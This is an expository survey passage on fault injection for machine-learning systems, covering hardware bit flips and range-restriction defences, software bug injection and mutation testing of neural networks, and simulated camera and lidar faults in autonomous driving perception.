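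Xie and colleagues traced the planner's weakness to unusually large activations followed by normalisation. In many transformers, normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current numbers instead of stored values from training, so a single error affects all of them. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. If an error turns the first into 100, the mean rises to 24.75 and the standard deviation to about 43. Normalisation then turns the other three, which were correct, into −0.59, −0.55 and −0.59, almost erasing the difference between 1 and −1.

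Chai and colleagues injected one to eight bit flips per run into six language models running on a GPU. More flips led to more abnormal outcomes, and vulnerability also depended on the model's size and design and on the difficulty of the task. The researchers counted a run as silent data corruption if any word or word fragment differed from the reference run. This standard is strict, since a harmless change of wording counts as much as a wrong answer to a calculation.

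For many applications, the more useful measure is how well the network performs its task after a fault. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) argue this for neural networks in general. They propose estimating accuracy after a transient error, whereas earlier work mostly estimated how often a device fails. Assessing the risk requires both measures. A network may give a different answer after many faults yet lose little accuracy, because the changes mostly affect images that were already difficult for it.

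### Testing a defence

Injection can also validate fault tolerance mechanisms, which is its classic purpose. One such mechanism limits how large an activation can become, since the most harmful bit flips tend to produce enormous numbers. This takes fewer resources than the obvious defence of running two copies of a network and comparing the results, which Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) consider too resource-intensive in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*.

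*Range restriction* limits the effect of hardware faults by keeping a network's activations within their normal range. Ranger and ClipAct are two well-known versions. The designer runs the network without faults on representative images and records the smallest and largest activations in each layer. Suppose a layer's activations always lie between 0 and 12 in these runs. During operation, the software replaces any activation above 12 with either 12 or a harmless value such as 0. A bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ can then add at most 12 to any activation in that layer.

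Keeping activations within limits takes roughly two comparisons per activation, plus storage for the limits, which is far less than running the network twice. But the limits have to come from images that cover the conditions of use, because the defence alters a correct value if an unusual but genuine scene produces an activation outside them.

The experimenter measures the benefit of protection by applying the same list of faults to the protected and unprotected networks. PyTorchALFI supports this directly, and the 11.8% for VGG-16 is the unprotected baseline in such a comparison. The experimenter should also run the protected network without faults to check whether the limits have lowered its accuracy.

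Range restriction misses any error that stays within the normal range. A weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 may go undetected, as may most errors in a well-quantised network. Xie and colleagues used a circuit to detect and clear abnormally large results in their language-model planner, but smaller errors that overlapped with normal activations still harmed performance. So they also transformed the planner's weights to spread its activations more evenly. Together with a scheme for adjusting the controller's voltage, these measures reduced computational energy by an average of 40.6% without lowering task quality.

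The choice of replacement value also matters. In the U-Net's last layer, scores normally range from about −6.8 to 11.8. If a bit flip makes the bias of one class enormous, reducing its score to 11.8 still gives that class the highest normal score at every pixel, so the network will still predict that class almost everywhere and the result will be as wrong as before. NaN needs a separate check because it is neither above the upper limit nor below the lower one.

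Mahmoud and colleagues duplicate only the most vulnerable feature maps. They estimate that this makes SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, ten times more resilient with 30% more computation. Duplication also catches moderate errors that range restriction would miss. But for this estimate they assumed that an error in one multiplication corrupts only one activation, and that the hardware already protects the memory.

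Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (*ESupNNet*, 2026) trained a second, small network to recognise when a fault has led to a wrong answer. It takes the main network's scores for all the classes as input. An image of a handwritten 7 usually produces a typical pattern of scores for the other digits, and a fault may disturb this pattern. They used injected faults to create the training data and to test the second network, and report over 90% accuracy in detecting single errors.

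Accuracy alone does not show whether such a detector is practical, because it counts missed errors and false alarms together. Real hardware faults are so rare that they affect almost none of the images a vehicle processes. With a camera taking 30 images a second, even a detector that wrongly rejected only 1% of correct results would raise 18 false alarms a minute.

### Do these flips match faults in real chips?

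When a fault ends up as wrong numbers, injecting it in software agrees fairly well with real hardware and more detailed simulation. Reagen and colleagues report validating Ares to within 12% of real hardware. Huang and colleagues compared MRFI with Saca-FI, which simulates an accelerator in more detail. In both tools, the high exponent bits caused most of the classification errors in VGG-16, and accuracy declined similarly as the number of bit flips increased. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to the order in which the accelerator moves data and to how a compiler arranges the calculations.

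The comparison with Saca-FI is weaker evidence than a comparison with a real chip, because two simulations can share a mistake, as can the injection techniques compared on MARS. Huang and colleagues also cite work that determined how errors in each hardware unit appear in the activations, then injected those patterns. This approach is more convincing than assuming that every fault flips one random bit, but it requires working out the patterns again for each accelerator design.

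A framework cannot show what happens when a fault strikes the circuits that control the calculation. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, studied such faults in a system for the Belle II particle physics experiment. A neural network on a programmable chip helps decide within 4.4 microseconds which particle collisions to record. The researchers simulated the chip at *register-transfer level*, which describes a circuit's signals and registers and how they change from one clock cycle to the next.

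The researchers injected 1,442,840 flips across 211,245 signals and looked for three kinds of failure. In a deadlock, part of the chip stops making progress. In a timeout, the run does not finish in time. In a packet-integrity violation, the output is not in the format the next device expects. All three can occur even when every weight is correct. About 45% of the signals were outside the neural network, in circuits that prepare its input, process its output or transmit the result.

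The results depended strongly on where the experimenters looked for failures. The existing checks monitored the network and the final output. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues also examined the connections between the stages, the average time to failure fell from 110 to 44 microseconds, because they noticed stalled stages sooner.

Neither figure predicts how long the system will run in practice because, to save simulation time, the team injected a fault every 1.8 microseconds, several orders of magnitude more often than radiation would cause one. At that rate, only 0.02% of the runs with faults across the whole chip ended without a failure. The study is useful for comparing the parts of the chip. It did not measure how often the chip delivered a well-formed but wrong result, so the failures it found are in addition to those a framework can find.

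Kučerák and colleagues tested the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They placed a tiny coil above its chip and sent short electromagnetic pulses into the chip while it ran one of three image classifiers. Some pulses had no measurable effect, some slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy, and some made the device hang until the experimenters switched its power off and on again.

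The most worrying outcome was a lasting collapse in accuracy. At the most sensitive positions, 18% to 31% of the pulses reduced accuracy to below 5%. The device kept returning answers without an error message, and accuracy did not recover until the experimenters reloaded the network. Pulses caused the same collapse when the device was idle with a network in memory, so checking the weights only when loading them is not enough. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly giving the device a reference image with a known answer, and using a separate timer to detect hangs.

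The experimenters could not observe the chip's internal state, so the collapse might have come from one wrong weight, many wrong weights or a damaged control setting. The 18% to 31% figure comes from pulses aimed at sensitive spots the team had searched for, not from faults in ordinary use. Kučerák and colleagues warn that their method does not replace neutron-beam tests.

A beam test exposes a working chip to far more neutrons than normal use does. Unlike the other methods, it can measure how often radiation causes failures. Engineers express the result as a *cross-section* σ, the number of failures divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. Multiplying σ by the particle flux Φ in the place of use gives the failure rate, λ = Φσ. If a chip fails 100 times after 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, σ is 10⁻⁸ square centimetres. At a flux of ten such neutrons per square centimetre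 per hour, it would fail about once in ten million hours. Engineers cannot tell from a beam test which bit caused each failure, so they still need injection to find out what to protect.

These comparisons show several ways in which single random flips can misstate the effects of real faults.

| What happens in the real chip | Why single random flips can mislead |
|---|---|
| The memory corrects single-bit errors | Flips in weights exaggerate the danger |
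| A fault strikes a control circuit | Hangs and malformed outputs are missing from the results |
| Many calculations share a faulty register or multiplier | One fault corrupts many values, but the tool changes only one |
| A fault in a weight stays until the next reload | A test that restores the weight after each image hides the lasting damage |
| The deployed network uses another number format | Different bits are dangerous |

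Some of the errors in the table raise the measured corruption rate and others lower it, so adding a safety margin to that rate cannot correct for them. For example, a chip with error-correcting memory may almost never have the weight flips that dominate many published campaigns, but faults in its control logic remain. Xie and colleagues left memory faults out of their study for this reason and injected errors only into the arithmetic.

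## Can mistakes in code, data and training be injected?

Defences against hardware faults do not help when the program itself is wrong. Defences against bugs include a monitor that checks results and a backup version written by another team. To test these, an experimenter has to inject a bug.

Mistakes in code, data and training are harder to inject than bit flips, which need only an address and a time. A bug is in the program from the start and takes effect only on some inputs. An experimenter also can't list every way to write wrong code, as they could list every bit in a memory.

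The bugs that threaten a system in use are the ones its developers failed to find, which Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, calls *residual faults*. A bug that crashes the program at every start is easy to inject, but developers would fix it before release. Natella cites the computer scientist Jim Gray, who suggested that most bugs in released software are hard to reproduce, because testing and years of use remove the others.

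### Seeded errors and mutants

Software engineers planted bugs long before dependability researchers did. In the 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed *error seeding* to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. Suppose someone plants 50 bugs, and the testers find 40 of them along with 60 bugs that were already there. Since they found 80% of the planted bugs, they probably found about 80% of the original ones, so the program started with about 75 and about 15 remain. The estimate is right only if planted bugs are as hard to find as original ones. If they are easier to find, the estimate of what remains is too low.

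*Mutation testing* measures the quality of a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as "<" in place of "≤". A test *kills* a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. If many mutants survive, the program needs better tests. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces the method to two assumptions from 1978. The first is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, and the second, called the *coupling effect*, is that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple mistakes will also detect more complex ones. Studies of conventional software have since found that tests that kill mutants tend to detect real bugs.

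Bug injection changes code in much the same way as mutation testing. Natella explains that it is used to evaluate the system's fault tolerance mechanisms, not its tests, so the experimenter runs a workload that resembles normal use. Mutation testers can use any mistake a programmer might make while writing the code, but dependability experimenters need mistakes that would remain after testing. One set of mutation operators for C has 71 kinds of change, whereas the main bug-injection technique has 13.

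### Imitating a bug by its error

Because bugs take so much work to create, some researchers inject the errors that bugs would cause. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, derived such errors from defects that users encountered in one release of a large IBM operating system. Each error has a type, a location and a condition that triggers it. The mix of error types was similar in Tandem's Guardian90 operating system, so it was probably not peculiar to IBM.

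An injector built for hardware faults can reproduce only some bugs. In an experiment from 2000, researchers took programs that the judges of a programming contest had accepted as correct, found the bugs the judges had missed, and tried to reproduce them with Xception, but failed for about 44% of the bugs. Natella explains that a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 differs from the correct one by a number in one instruction, and "<" differs from "≤" by one branch instruction. But leaving out a function call changes how the compiler translates several statements, so the injector would have to alter many instructions consistently. It therefore could not reproduce bugs in an algorithm or in a program's overall design.

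In *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén compared the two approaches on a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable across the runway. Its computers measure how fast the cable unwinds and control the brakes. A program listed 991 places in the master computer's code where a bug would be plausible, and the researchers picked 200 at random and wrote the bugs in by hand. They injected these bugs 1,600 times, with simulated aircraft of various weights and speeds. They also injected 5,400 errors at set times, regardless of what the code was doing. Preparing the bugs took about 120 times as long as preparing the errors.

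With bugs, the aircraft's weight and speed influenced the kind of failure more than the type of bug did, whereas with timed errors the type of error mattered more. This makes sense because a bug needs the right input to act, while a timed error appears regardless. Timed errors are an easy way to see how a system copes with a wrong internal state, but they lose the link between input and failure that is typical of bugs. Christmansson and colleagues also tried to define errors that would mimic each of the 200 bugs exactly at the moment the program reached it, but could not do so for 15 of them.

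### Operators from bugs in the field

To inject bugs into code, an experimenter needs a list of realistic mistakes. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, describes a study of 668 bugs in 12 open-source programs, including text editors, games and the Linux kernel. The researchers read the patches that corrected these bugs after release, since a patch shows what was missing or wrong. They sorted the bugs with the Orthogonal Defect Classification, which classifies a bug by the change that corrects it, and compared the results with Christmansson and Chillarege's data.

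| Type of bug | What was wrong | Open-source programs | IBM operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A variable received a wrong value or none | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Checking | A condition was missing or incorrect | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Interface | Parts of the program exchanged wrong information | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Algorithm | A procedure needed rewriting, but not a new design | 40.1% | 43.4% |
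| Function | A larger capability was missing or wrong | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The two mixes are similar even though the programs differ, which suggests to Duraes and colleagues that the mix is fairly general. It still varies a lot between individual programs. Checking bugs made up 45% of the sample from the text editor Joe but 8% of that from ScummVM, a program for running old adventure games. The comparison also leaves out timing bugs, such as two processes changing the same data at once, because the patches contained no information about them.

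Code was missing in 64.2% of the bugs, wrong in 33.1%, and superfluous in only 2.7%. One patch corrected an "if" statement that displayed the message "Function name required". The condition lacked a second part that should have suppressed the message when a setting called "skip" was on, so the faulty program still worked correctly when "skip" was off.

*Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* turned such findings into rules for changing machine code, and the resulting technique is G-SWFIT, the Generic Software Fault Injection Technique. It works on machine code because companies often buy components without the source code. Each rule, or *operator*, consists of a pattern to search for and a change to make. The most common type in the field study was a missing "if" statement together with the statements inside it, which accounted for roughly a tenth of all the bugs. In the car example,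 the correct code might be:

```
if (distance < 0) {
    distance = last_valid_distance;
}
set_brakes(distance);
```

With the bug, only the last line remains:

```
set_brakes(distance);
```

In machine code, the "if" is a comparison followed by a conditional jump, which skips the statements in braces when the condition is false. The operator makes the jump unconditional, so the processor always skips them. The car then works normally until the sensor reports a negative distance.

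Further rules keep the injected bugs close to those found in the field. Natella lists three for this operator: the "if" must have no "else" branch, must not be the only statement in its block, and must contain no loops and at most five statements. Another operator removes a function call, but only if the program ignores the return value, because a programmer could hardly forget a call whose result the next line uses.

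Natella found that injecting bugs by searching machine code for patterns sometimes produces bugs that correspond to no mistake in the source code, and misses places where a programmer could have made one. One cause is macros, pieces of code that a programmer writes once and the preprocessor copies into many places.

The operators also leave out some important kinds of bug. None of the 13 produces a timing bug, so Natella developed a separate technique for those. *Emulating representative software vulnerabilities using field data* cites earlier research in which bug injection could emulate only a minority of security vulnerabilities, and derives new operators from published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Xen hypervisor and other software.

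### Using injected bugs to improve a design

Natella describes how one group used injected bugs to design a file cache, which holds recently written files in memory. A *write-through* cache also writes each change to disk immediately, which is safe but slow. A *write-back* cache delays writing to disk, so it is faster but can lose or damage data when the operating system crashes. The group wanted the speed of write-back with the safety of write-through. They injected bugs and bit flips into the FreeBSD operating system to make it crash, then checked the files.

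The write-through cache had corrupted data in 46 of 1,500 tests, or 3.1%, and FreeBSD's normal write-back cache in 39.3%. After each round, the designers studied what had gone wrong and revised their own cache. Its corruption rate fell from 6.9% to 3.3% and then to 1.9%, so the final version was at least as safe as write-through.

These rates give each type of fault the same weight, but in real systems some types are more common than others. In later work on the cache, the designers weighted the types by their frequency in field data. Equal weights gave a disk corruption rate of 1.08%. The mix of bugs in IBM's MVS operating system, nearly two-thirds of them synchronisation bugs, gave 0.18%, and the mix in a Tandem system gave 1.25%. Changing the weights therefore changed the estimate from the same crash tests by up to a factor of about seven, though the differences are uncertain because the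 margins of error were almost as large as the estimates.

### Would tests have caught the injected bugs?

An injected bug of a realistic type is still unrepresentative if the developers would have found it before release. Natella checked for such bugs in the MySQL and PostgreSQL databases and RTEMS, a small operating system for embedded computers. He injected every bug that the G-SWFIT operators allow in the parts of each system that the tests exercised, this time in the source code. He then ran 50 of the developers' own tests against each bug, 3.8 million runs in all, and classed a bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests failed.

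| System | Lines of code | Injected bugs | Bugs that more than half of the tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 231,851 | 39,539 | 14.57% |
| PostgreSQL | 366,844 | 32,915 | 23.13% |
| RTEMS | 5,863 | 3,962 | 72.23% |

RTEMS did worst because it is small and its developers test it thoroughly. Its full test suite runs 96% of its code, compared with 76% for MySQL, which leaves little untested code where an injected bug could go unnoticed.

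The exact threshold hardly affects these figures, because most bugs failed either fewer than 20% of the tests or more than 90%. But the criterion is generous. Natella counts a bug that fails 5 of the 50 tests as representative, although a developer needs only one failed test to notice a bug, so this one would not normally reach users. His sample sizes imply that about 30% of the MySQL bugs passed all 50 tests, and the full set of 469 tests would presumably catch some of those, so at most about 30% were realistic by this stricter standard.

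Natella checked his classification with a different workload. He took about 9,200 of the MySQL bugs that had caused at most three tests to fail and ran each for half an hour under TPC-C, a benchmark that imitates a busy business database. Only 2.44% caused a failure. This confirms that the bugs are hard to trigger, but it also makes experiments with them slow. At that rate, an experimenter who wants to see a defence respond to 1,000 failures needs about 41,000 half-hour runs, or more than two years on one machine. Bugs that are easier to trigger may be better for finding flaws in a recovery routine.

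An experimenter can raise the share of representative bugs by choosing where to inject them. Natella found that the bugs tests caught easily and the bugs they missed did not differ significantly in type, but clearly differed in location. In RTEMS, about 28% of all injected bugs were representative, compared with 82% in the functions where that share was above average.

That figure assumes a perfect choice of functions, which an experimenter does not know in advance. Natella therefore predicted which to choose from simple measures of each function's complexity: its number of lines, its number of paths, and the number of other functions it calls or is called by. A decision tree trained on components with known results increased the share of representative bugs by 4% to 26%, depending on the system. A clustering method, which needs no such examples, increased it by 2% to 16%. The selection also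 removed up to 69% of the bugs, which shortens a campaign considerably. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) presents this filter as an automatic addition to existing injection techniques.

### Where is the bug in a neural network?

These operators still apply to the ordinary code around a neural network, such as the routine that scales the camera image or the one that discards boxes with low scores. But most of the network's behaviour comes from its weights and the arrangement of its layers, not from its code. The same few routines for multiplying and adding can run a network that detects pedestrians or one that reads traffic signs. If a detector overlooks cyclists because the training images contained hardly any, deleting an "if" statement cannot reproduce the problem.

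Mistakes can be in the training data or the training program. According to Ahmed and colleagues, common faults in data are missing values, wrong labels, outliers and duplicates. Common faults in training programs are an unsuitable loss function and an unsuitable learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights.

What counts as a fault is less clear in neural networks than in ordinary software. Duraes and colleagues point out that defining a fault requires a notion of correctness. They could assume that each program's specification was correct, but no specification lists a network's correct weights. In practice, researchers treat a choice as a fault if changing it gives a better network. Ahmed and colleagues had to do this with CleanML, a collection of faulty datasets without definitive corrected versions. They applied every relevant cleaning method to each dataset, trained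 a network on each result, and treated the version that gave the best performance as correct.

### Mutating the training

DeepMutation, a framework from 2018, applied mutation testing to neural networks. Its *pre-training* operators alter the data or the training program, for example by duplicating examples, changing labels or removing a layer, and the tool then trains a new network. DeepCrime, from 2021, bases its operators on real faults that its developers collected from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow, projects on GitHub and interviews with experts. They proposed 35 operators and implemented 24, of which these are examples:

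| Mistake | What DeepCrime does |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Replaces the labels of a chosen share of the training data |
| Missing examples | Deletes a chosen share |
| Too few examples of rare classes | Deletes examples from classes that are already small |
| Confusion between two classes | Copies the examples of a large class and gives the copies another label |
| Noisy inputs | Adds noise to a chosen share of the inputs |
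| Unsuitable learning rate | Lowers the rate |
| Unsuitable activation function | Replaces the function in one layer |

A *post-training* operator changes a trained network. DeepMutation++ can add noise to weights, shuffle them, silence a unit or remove a layer. The resulting faults resemble the hardware faults that a bit-flip tool injects more than they resemble a programmer's mistakes. Post-training operators save time because the network doesn't need retraining. Ahmed and colleagues cite two comparisons in which post-training mutation was about 61 and 150 times faster.

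The size of a fault matters as much as its type. If DeepCrime deletes 1% of the training data, the network may not change noticeably, and if it deletes 99%, any test will reveal the damage. By default, the tool therefore searches for a setting whose effect is detectable, but not too easily. This produces useful mutants, but their severity comes from the search rather than from data on how many labels are wrong in practice.

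### When does a mutant count as different?

A test kills a mutant of an ordinary program if the mutant's output differs from the original's even once. But training a neural network involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same network trained twice on the same data will disagree with itself about some images. A single disagreement between a mutant and the original therefore doesn't show that the injected mistake caused it.

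DeepCrime instead trains both the original model and the mutant several times, by default 20 times each according to *DeepMetis* (2021), and compares the two sets of accuracies. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference between the sets is statistically significant, as *MuFF* (2025) explains.

Whether a mutant counts as different from the original network depends on how many times each is trained. Suppose the original has an average accuracy of 98.0% and the mutant 97.8%, and that accuracy varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With five trainings of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/5), or about 0.13 points. The difference of 0.2 points is only 1.6 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 20 trainings of each, the standard error falls to 0.06 points and the same difference is clearly significant. With thousands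 of trainings, even a trivial difference would be significant, so a sensible criterion also sets a minimum size for the difference.

A mutant near the significance threshold can also get a different result when the experiment is repeated. In this example with 20 trainings, a true difference of about 0.13 points would be significant in roughly half of repetitions. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) criticises DeepCrime for such unstable results and proposes replacing the single test with a probabilistic treatment.

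Repeated training also takes a long time. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants for each real fault. Training each mutant 20 times would require 3,060 runs. If one run takes a day, as it easily can for a large detector, that is more than eight years on one machine. Ahmed and colleagues used small networks and trained each mutant five times, and some of their subjects still took days.

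### Wrong, missing and repeated training examples

Average accuracy can hide dangerous effects of faulty data. Suppose 1% of the objects in the test images are cyclists, and a fault removes most of the cyclists from the training data. If the share of cyclists the network recognises drops from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which a statistical test might miss and a developer might accept. Experimenters who inject data faults into learned perception should therefore compare the results for each class.

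The pattern of the injected fault matters too. Suppose a tool relabels 10% of the cyclists at random, spreading them over nine other classes. Each wrong class receives only about 1% of the cyclists, and 90% keep the correct label, so the network can still learn what a cyclist looks like. Now suppose instead that human labellers marked every cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian, and that these cyclists also make up 10% of the total. The share of wrong labels is the same, but the training data contain no correct example of that view, so the network will probably learn the mistake. Random relabelling can therefore make a network seem more tolerant of bad labels than it would be in practice.

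Duplicating training examples gives them more weight, which may do little harm by itself. But if copies of the same image are in both the training and test data, the network is tested on an image it has already seen, so its measured accuracy rises even though it is no better on new images.

Injection is useful for comparing defences against such faults because the experimenter also has the clean data. Suppose a network reaches 95% accuracy with clean training data and 89% after wrong labels are injected. If a method that finds and corrects suspicious labels brings accuracy back to 93%, it has recovered four of the six lost points. To compare two methods fairly, the experimenter should give both the same faulty data, repeat each training several times, and test on data without injected faults. Running each method on the clean data as well can reveal damage that would otherwise go unnoticed.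 For example, a method that removes unusual examples may remove the few correct images of a rare object.

### How realistic are the mutants?

Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with real faults. Reproducible real faults are scarce, and one study they cite could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. From the 221 faults in four public collections, they selected 86 that ran in a common environment and changed the network's answers without crashing it. Of these, 19 were in training data and 67 were in training programs, most often unsuitable activation functions or settings such as the learning rate.

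For each fault, they trained the faulty version and the corrected version five times. They then made mutants of the corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. For every test input, they calculated a *killing probability*, the share of the five comparisons in which the original network was right and the altered one wrong. Suppose three images give these results:

| Image | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
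|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

*Coupling strength* is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's sum, here 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. It is high if the inputs that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. *Behavioural similarity* is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, here 0.8/2.2 = 0.36. It is much lower because the mutant has no effect on image C, where the real fault always causes a mistake. Strong coupling may be enough for choosing tests, but an experimenter who wants to know how a car behaves with a badly trained detector also needs high similarity, because this mutant doesn't reproduce the real fault's mistakes on image C.

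Mutants created before training were significantly closer to the real faults on both measures than those created afterwards, and the advantage held across individual operators. This supports injecting a training mistake before training and letting the network learn from it. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless want better post-training operators, because retraining is so resource-intensive. *MuFF* offers two such operators, but Ahmed and colleagues left it out because it had few operators and had not been peer reviewed.

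Part of the advantage may come from the retraining itself. If any version of the network gets a difficult image right in half of its trainings, the original will be right and a retrained version wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons, even if nothing has been changed. This applies to both the real faults and the pre-training mutants, so they will seem similar on difficult images whatever the mutation was. A post-training mutant starts from the original's weights and lacks this shared variation. DeepCrime discards mutants whose accuracy does not differ significantly from the original's, but difficult images still add to the similarity of those that remain. Comparing the real faults with a retrained copy that has no mutation would show how large this effect is.

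Another difficulty is that real faults often occur together. Many of the faulty training programs contained several mistakes, whereas DeepCrime makes one change at a time. Mistakes can behave differently in combination than alone. For example, a poor learning rate can hide the effect of a poor loss function. An experimenter could inject several changes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 24 operators already give 276 pairs without counting the different settings for each operator.

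Some researchers object that changing the training data is not mutation. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* reports their argument that training data serve as a test suite, because developers adjust the network until it gives the right answers for them. On this view, removing examples changes the tests and not the product. The distinction matters for the theory of mutation testing but hardly for dependability, because a detector that learned from wrong labels is faulty either way and the vehicle has to tolerate the fault.

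A more serious limitation is that all 86 faults concern classification, in which the network gives one answer per input. The networks had between 3 and 29 layers, and many were trained on standard sets of small images, such as handwritten digits. An object detector can also put a box in the wrong place, report one object twice or lose it for a few frames, and a count of right and wrong answers does not capture these errors. Researchers would need real training faults from detectors, and a measure that compares boxes object by object, to judge whether a mutant of a detector is realistic.

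## How are sensor faults injected into learned perception?

A detector whose hardware, code and training are sound can still miss a pedestrian if a sensor sends it wrong data. Experimenters imitate this by changing the camera image or the lidar's measurements before the network processes them.

### Broken sensors, hard environments and crafted inputs

A camera has a fault in the classic sense when dead pixels, lost frames, a cracked or dirty lens, or a slipped mount keep it from delivering a correct picture of the road. In fog or glare, a camera that works perfectly may still deliver an image with too little information for the network. Safety engineers call a detector that fails in such conditions functionally insufficient, not faulty. An *adversarial example*, which is an image or object that someone has altered to fool a network, is an attack.

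Studies often mix these categories. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) puts faulty sensors, fog, rain and oddities such as broken road signs into a single class of "data faults". *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates "active faults", which come from damage to the sensor, from "passive faults", which come from its surroundings, but counts both mud on the lens and dazzling headlights as passive. One way to tell these two apart is to ask whether a clean, undamaged sensor of the same type would produce the same data. Headlights would dazzle that sensor too, so only the muddy lens is a fault.

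The same tools can imitate both faults and hard environments because the network receives only numbers. Mist on the lens and fog in the air both lower an image's contrast, for example. But mist on the lens obscures near and distant objects equally, while fog obscures distant objects more and also affects the lidar. To simulate fog properly, an experimenter therefore needs to know how far away each part of the scene is.

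Inputs crafted to fool a network require a different test from sensor faults. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness as the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions *c*, weighted by how often each occurs. Here *f(x)* is the network's answer for image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. They define adversarial robustness as the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over small changes δ tailored to the network. Sensor faults, such as mud on a camera lens, are not tailored to the network, so the average is the right measure for them.

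### From a damaged camera to an altered image

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor of a camera and listed how each can fail. They then wrote a software library that imitates the effects on the image, and chose 130 configurations for their experiments. These are some of them:

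| Failure | What the software does to the image | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | Turns pixels black | 1, 50, 200 or 500 scattered pixels, or whole lines |
| Lens out of focus | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Squares from 1 to 25 pixels wide |
| Broken shutter or iris | Changes the brightness | Ten factors from 0 (black) to 15 (almost white) |
| Scratched, dirty or wet lens | Lays another picture over the image | 16 pictures of scratches, 36 of dirt, 5 of rain |
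| Failed noise reduction | Adds random numbers to the pixels | Ten levels |

They left out failures that produce no image at all, as well as those without one definite effect, such as heat damage.

Tian and colleagues compute raindrops on the lens with a formula instead of using ready-made pictures. Outside a streak of rain, a pixel keeps its original brightness *I*. Inside one, the new brightness is

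t × I + (1 − t) × N,

where *t* is the transparency of the streak and *N* is a random number that imitates the distortion of light by the water. If *I* is 200, *t* is 0.7 and *N* is 10, the pixel darkens to 143. The experimenter can vary the number, length, angle and transparency of the streaks.

The software also has to reproduce how a fault behaves over time. A scratch stays in the same place in every frame, whereas a loose connection comes and goes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A test on unrelated photographs cannot distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting one, so experimenters also need video or a driving simulator.

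### Missing, displaced and added lidar points

A lidar measures how long its laser pulses take to return from surrounding objects and outputs a *point cloud*, a list of points with three coordinates each. Most lidar faults therefore delete, move or add points.

A lidar loses points when a laser wears out or mud covers the housing. Losing one beam of a 32-beam lidar removes about a thirty-second of the points, but a small or distant object may have had only a few to begin with. False points can appear when the receiver picks up pulses from another vehicle's lidar, an effect called *crosstalk*.

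When a bump in the road shifts the lidar's mount, it displaces the points the lidar records. Tian and colleagues model a change in the lidar's direction by multiplying every point's coordinates by a rotation matrix. The error grows with distance. A rotation of one degree moves a point 10 metres away by 0.17 metres and a point 50 metres away by 0.87 metres. An error of 0.87 metres can be enough to make a vehicle in the next lane appear to be partly in the car's own lane.

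### A lost or repeated frame

Sensor data can also be correct but late. Suppose a camera takes 20 frames a second on a car travelling at 15 metres a second. The car covers 0.75 metres in the 50 milliseconds between frames. If a frame is lost, or the camera sends the previous one again, the software uses data that is 50 milliseconds older than it should be, and the car travels another 0.75 metres before new data arrives. Ten lost or repeated frames in a row delay new data by half a second, during which the car travels 7.5 metres.

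In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) calculate a vehicle's stopping distance as the sum of the distances travelled while recognising a hazard, reacting to it and braking. For a computer, they take the longest recognition time to be the interval between frames, which is 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second. A single stale frame therefore doubles the longest recognition time.

A repeated frame can be worse than a missing one, because the software can detect a gap in the data and allow for it, but it may treat a repeated frame with a new time stamp as current. Suppose the car is approaching a parked lorry and the software estimates speed from successive frames. The distance to the lorry should shrink by 0.75 metres per frame, but in the repeated frame it stays the same, so the software calculates a closing speed of zero. In the next frame the distance has shrunk by 1.5 metres, which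 gives 30 metres a second, twice the true speed.

AVFI, the tool that Jha, Banerjee and colleagues developed, can also delay, drop or reorder data inside the driving system. In one experiment, they delayed the network's commands to the vehicle and found that traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly. Their simulator ran at 15 frames a second, so a 30-frame delay meant the car acted on information two seconds old.

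### Effects on detectors and driving agents

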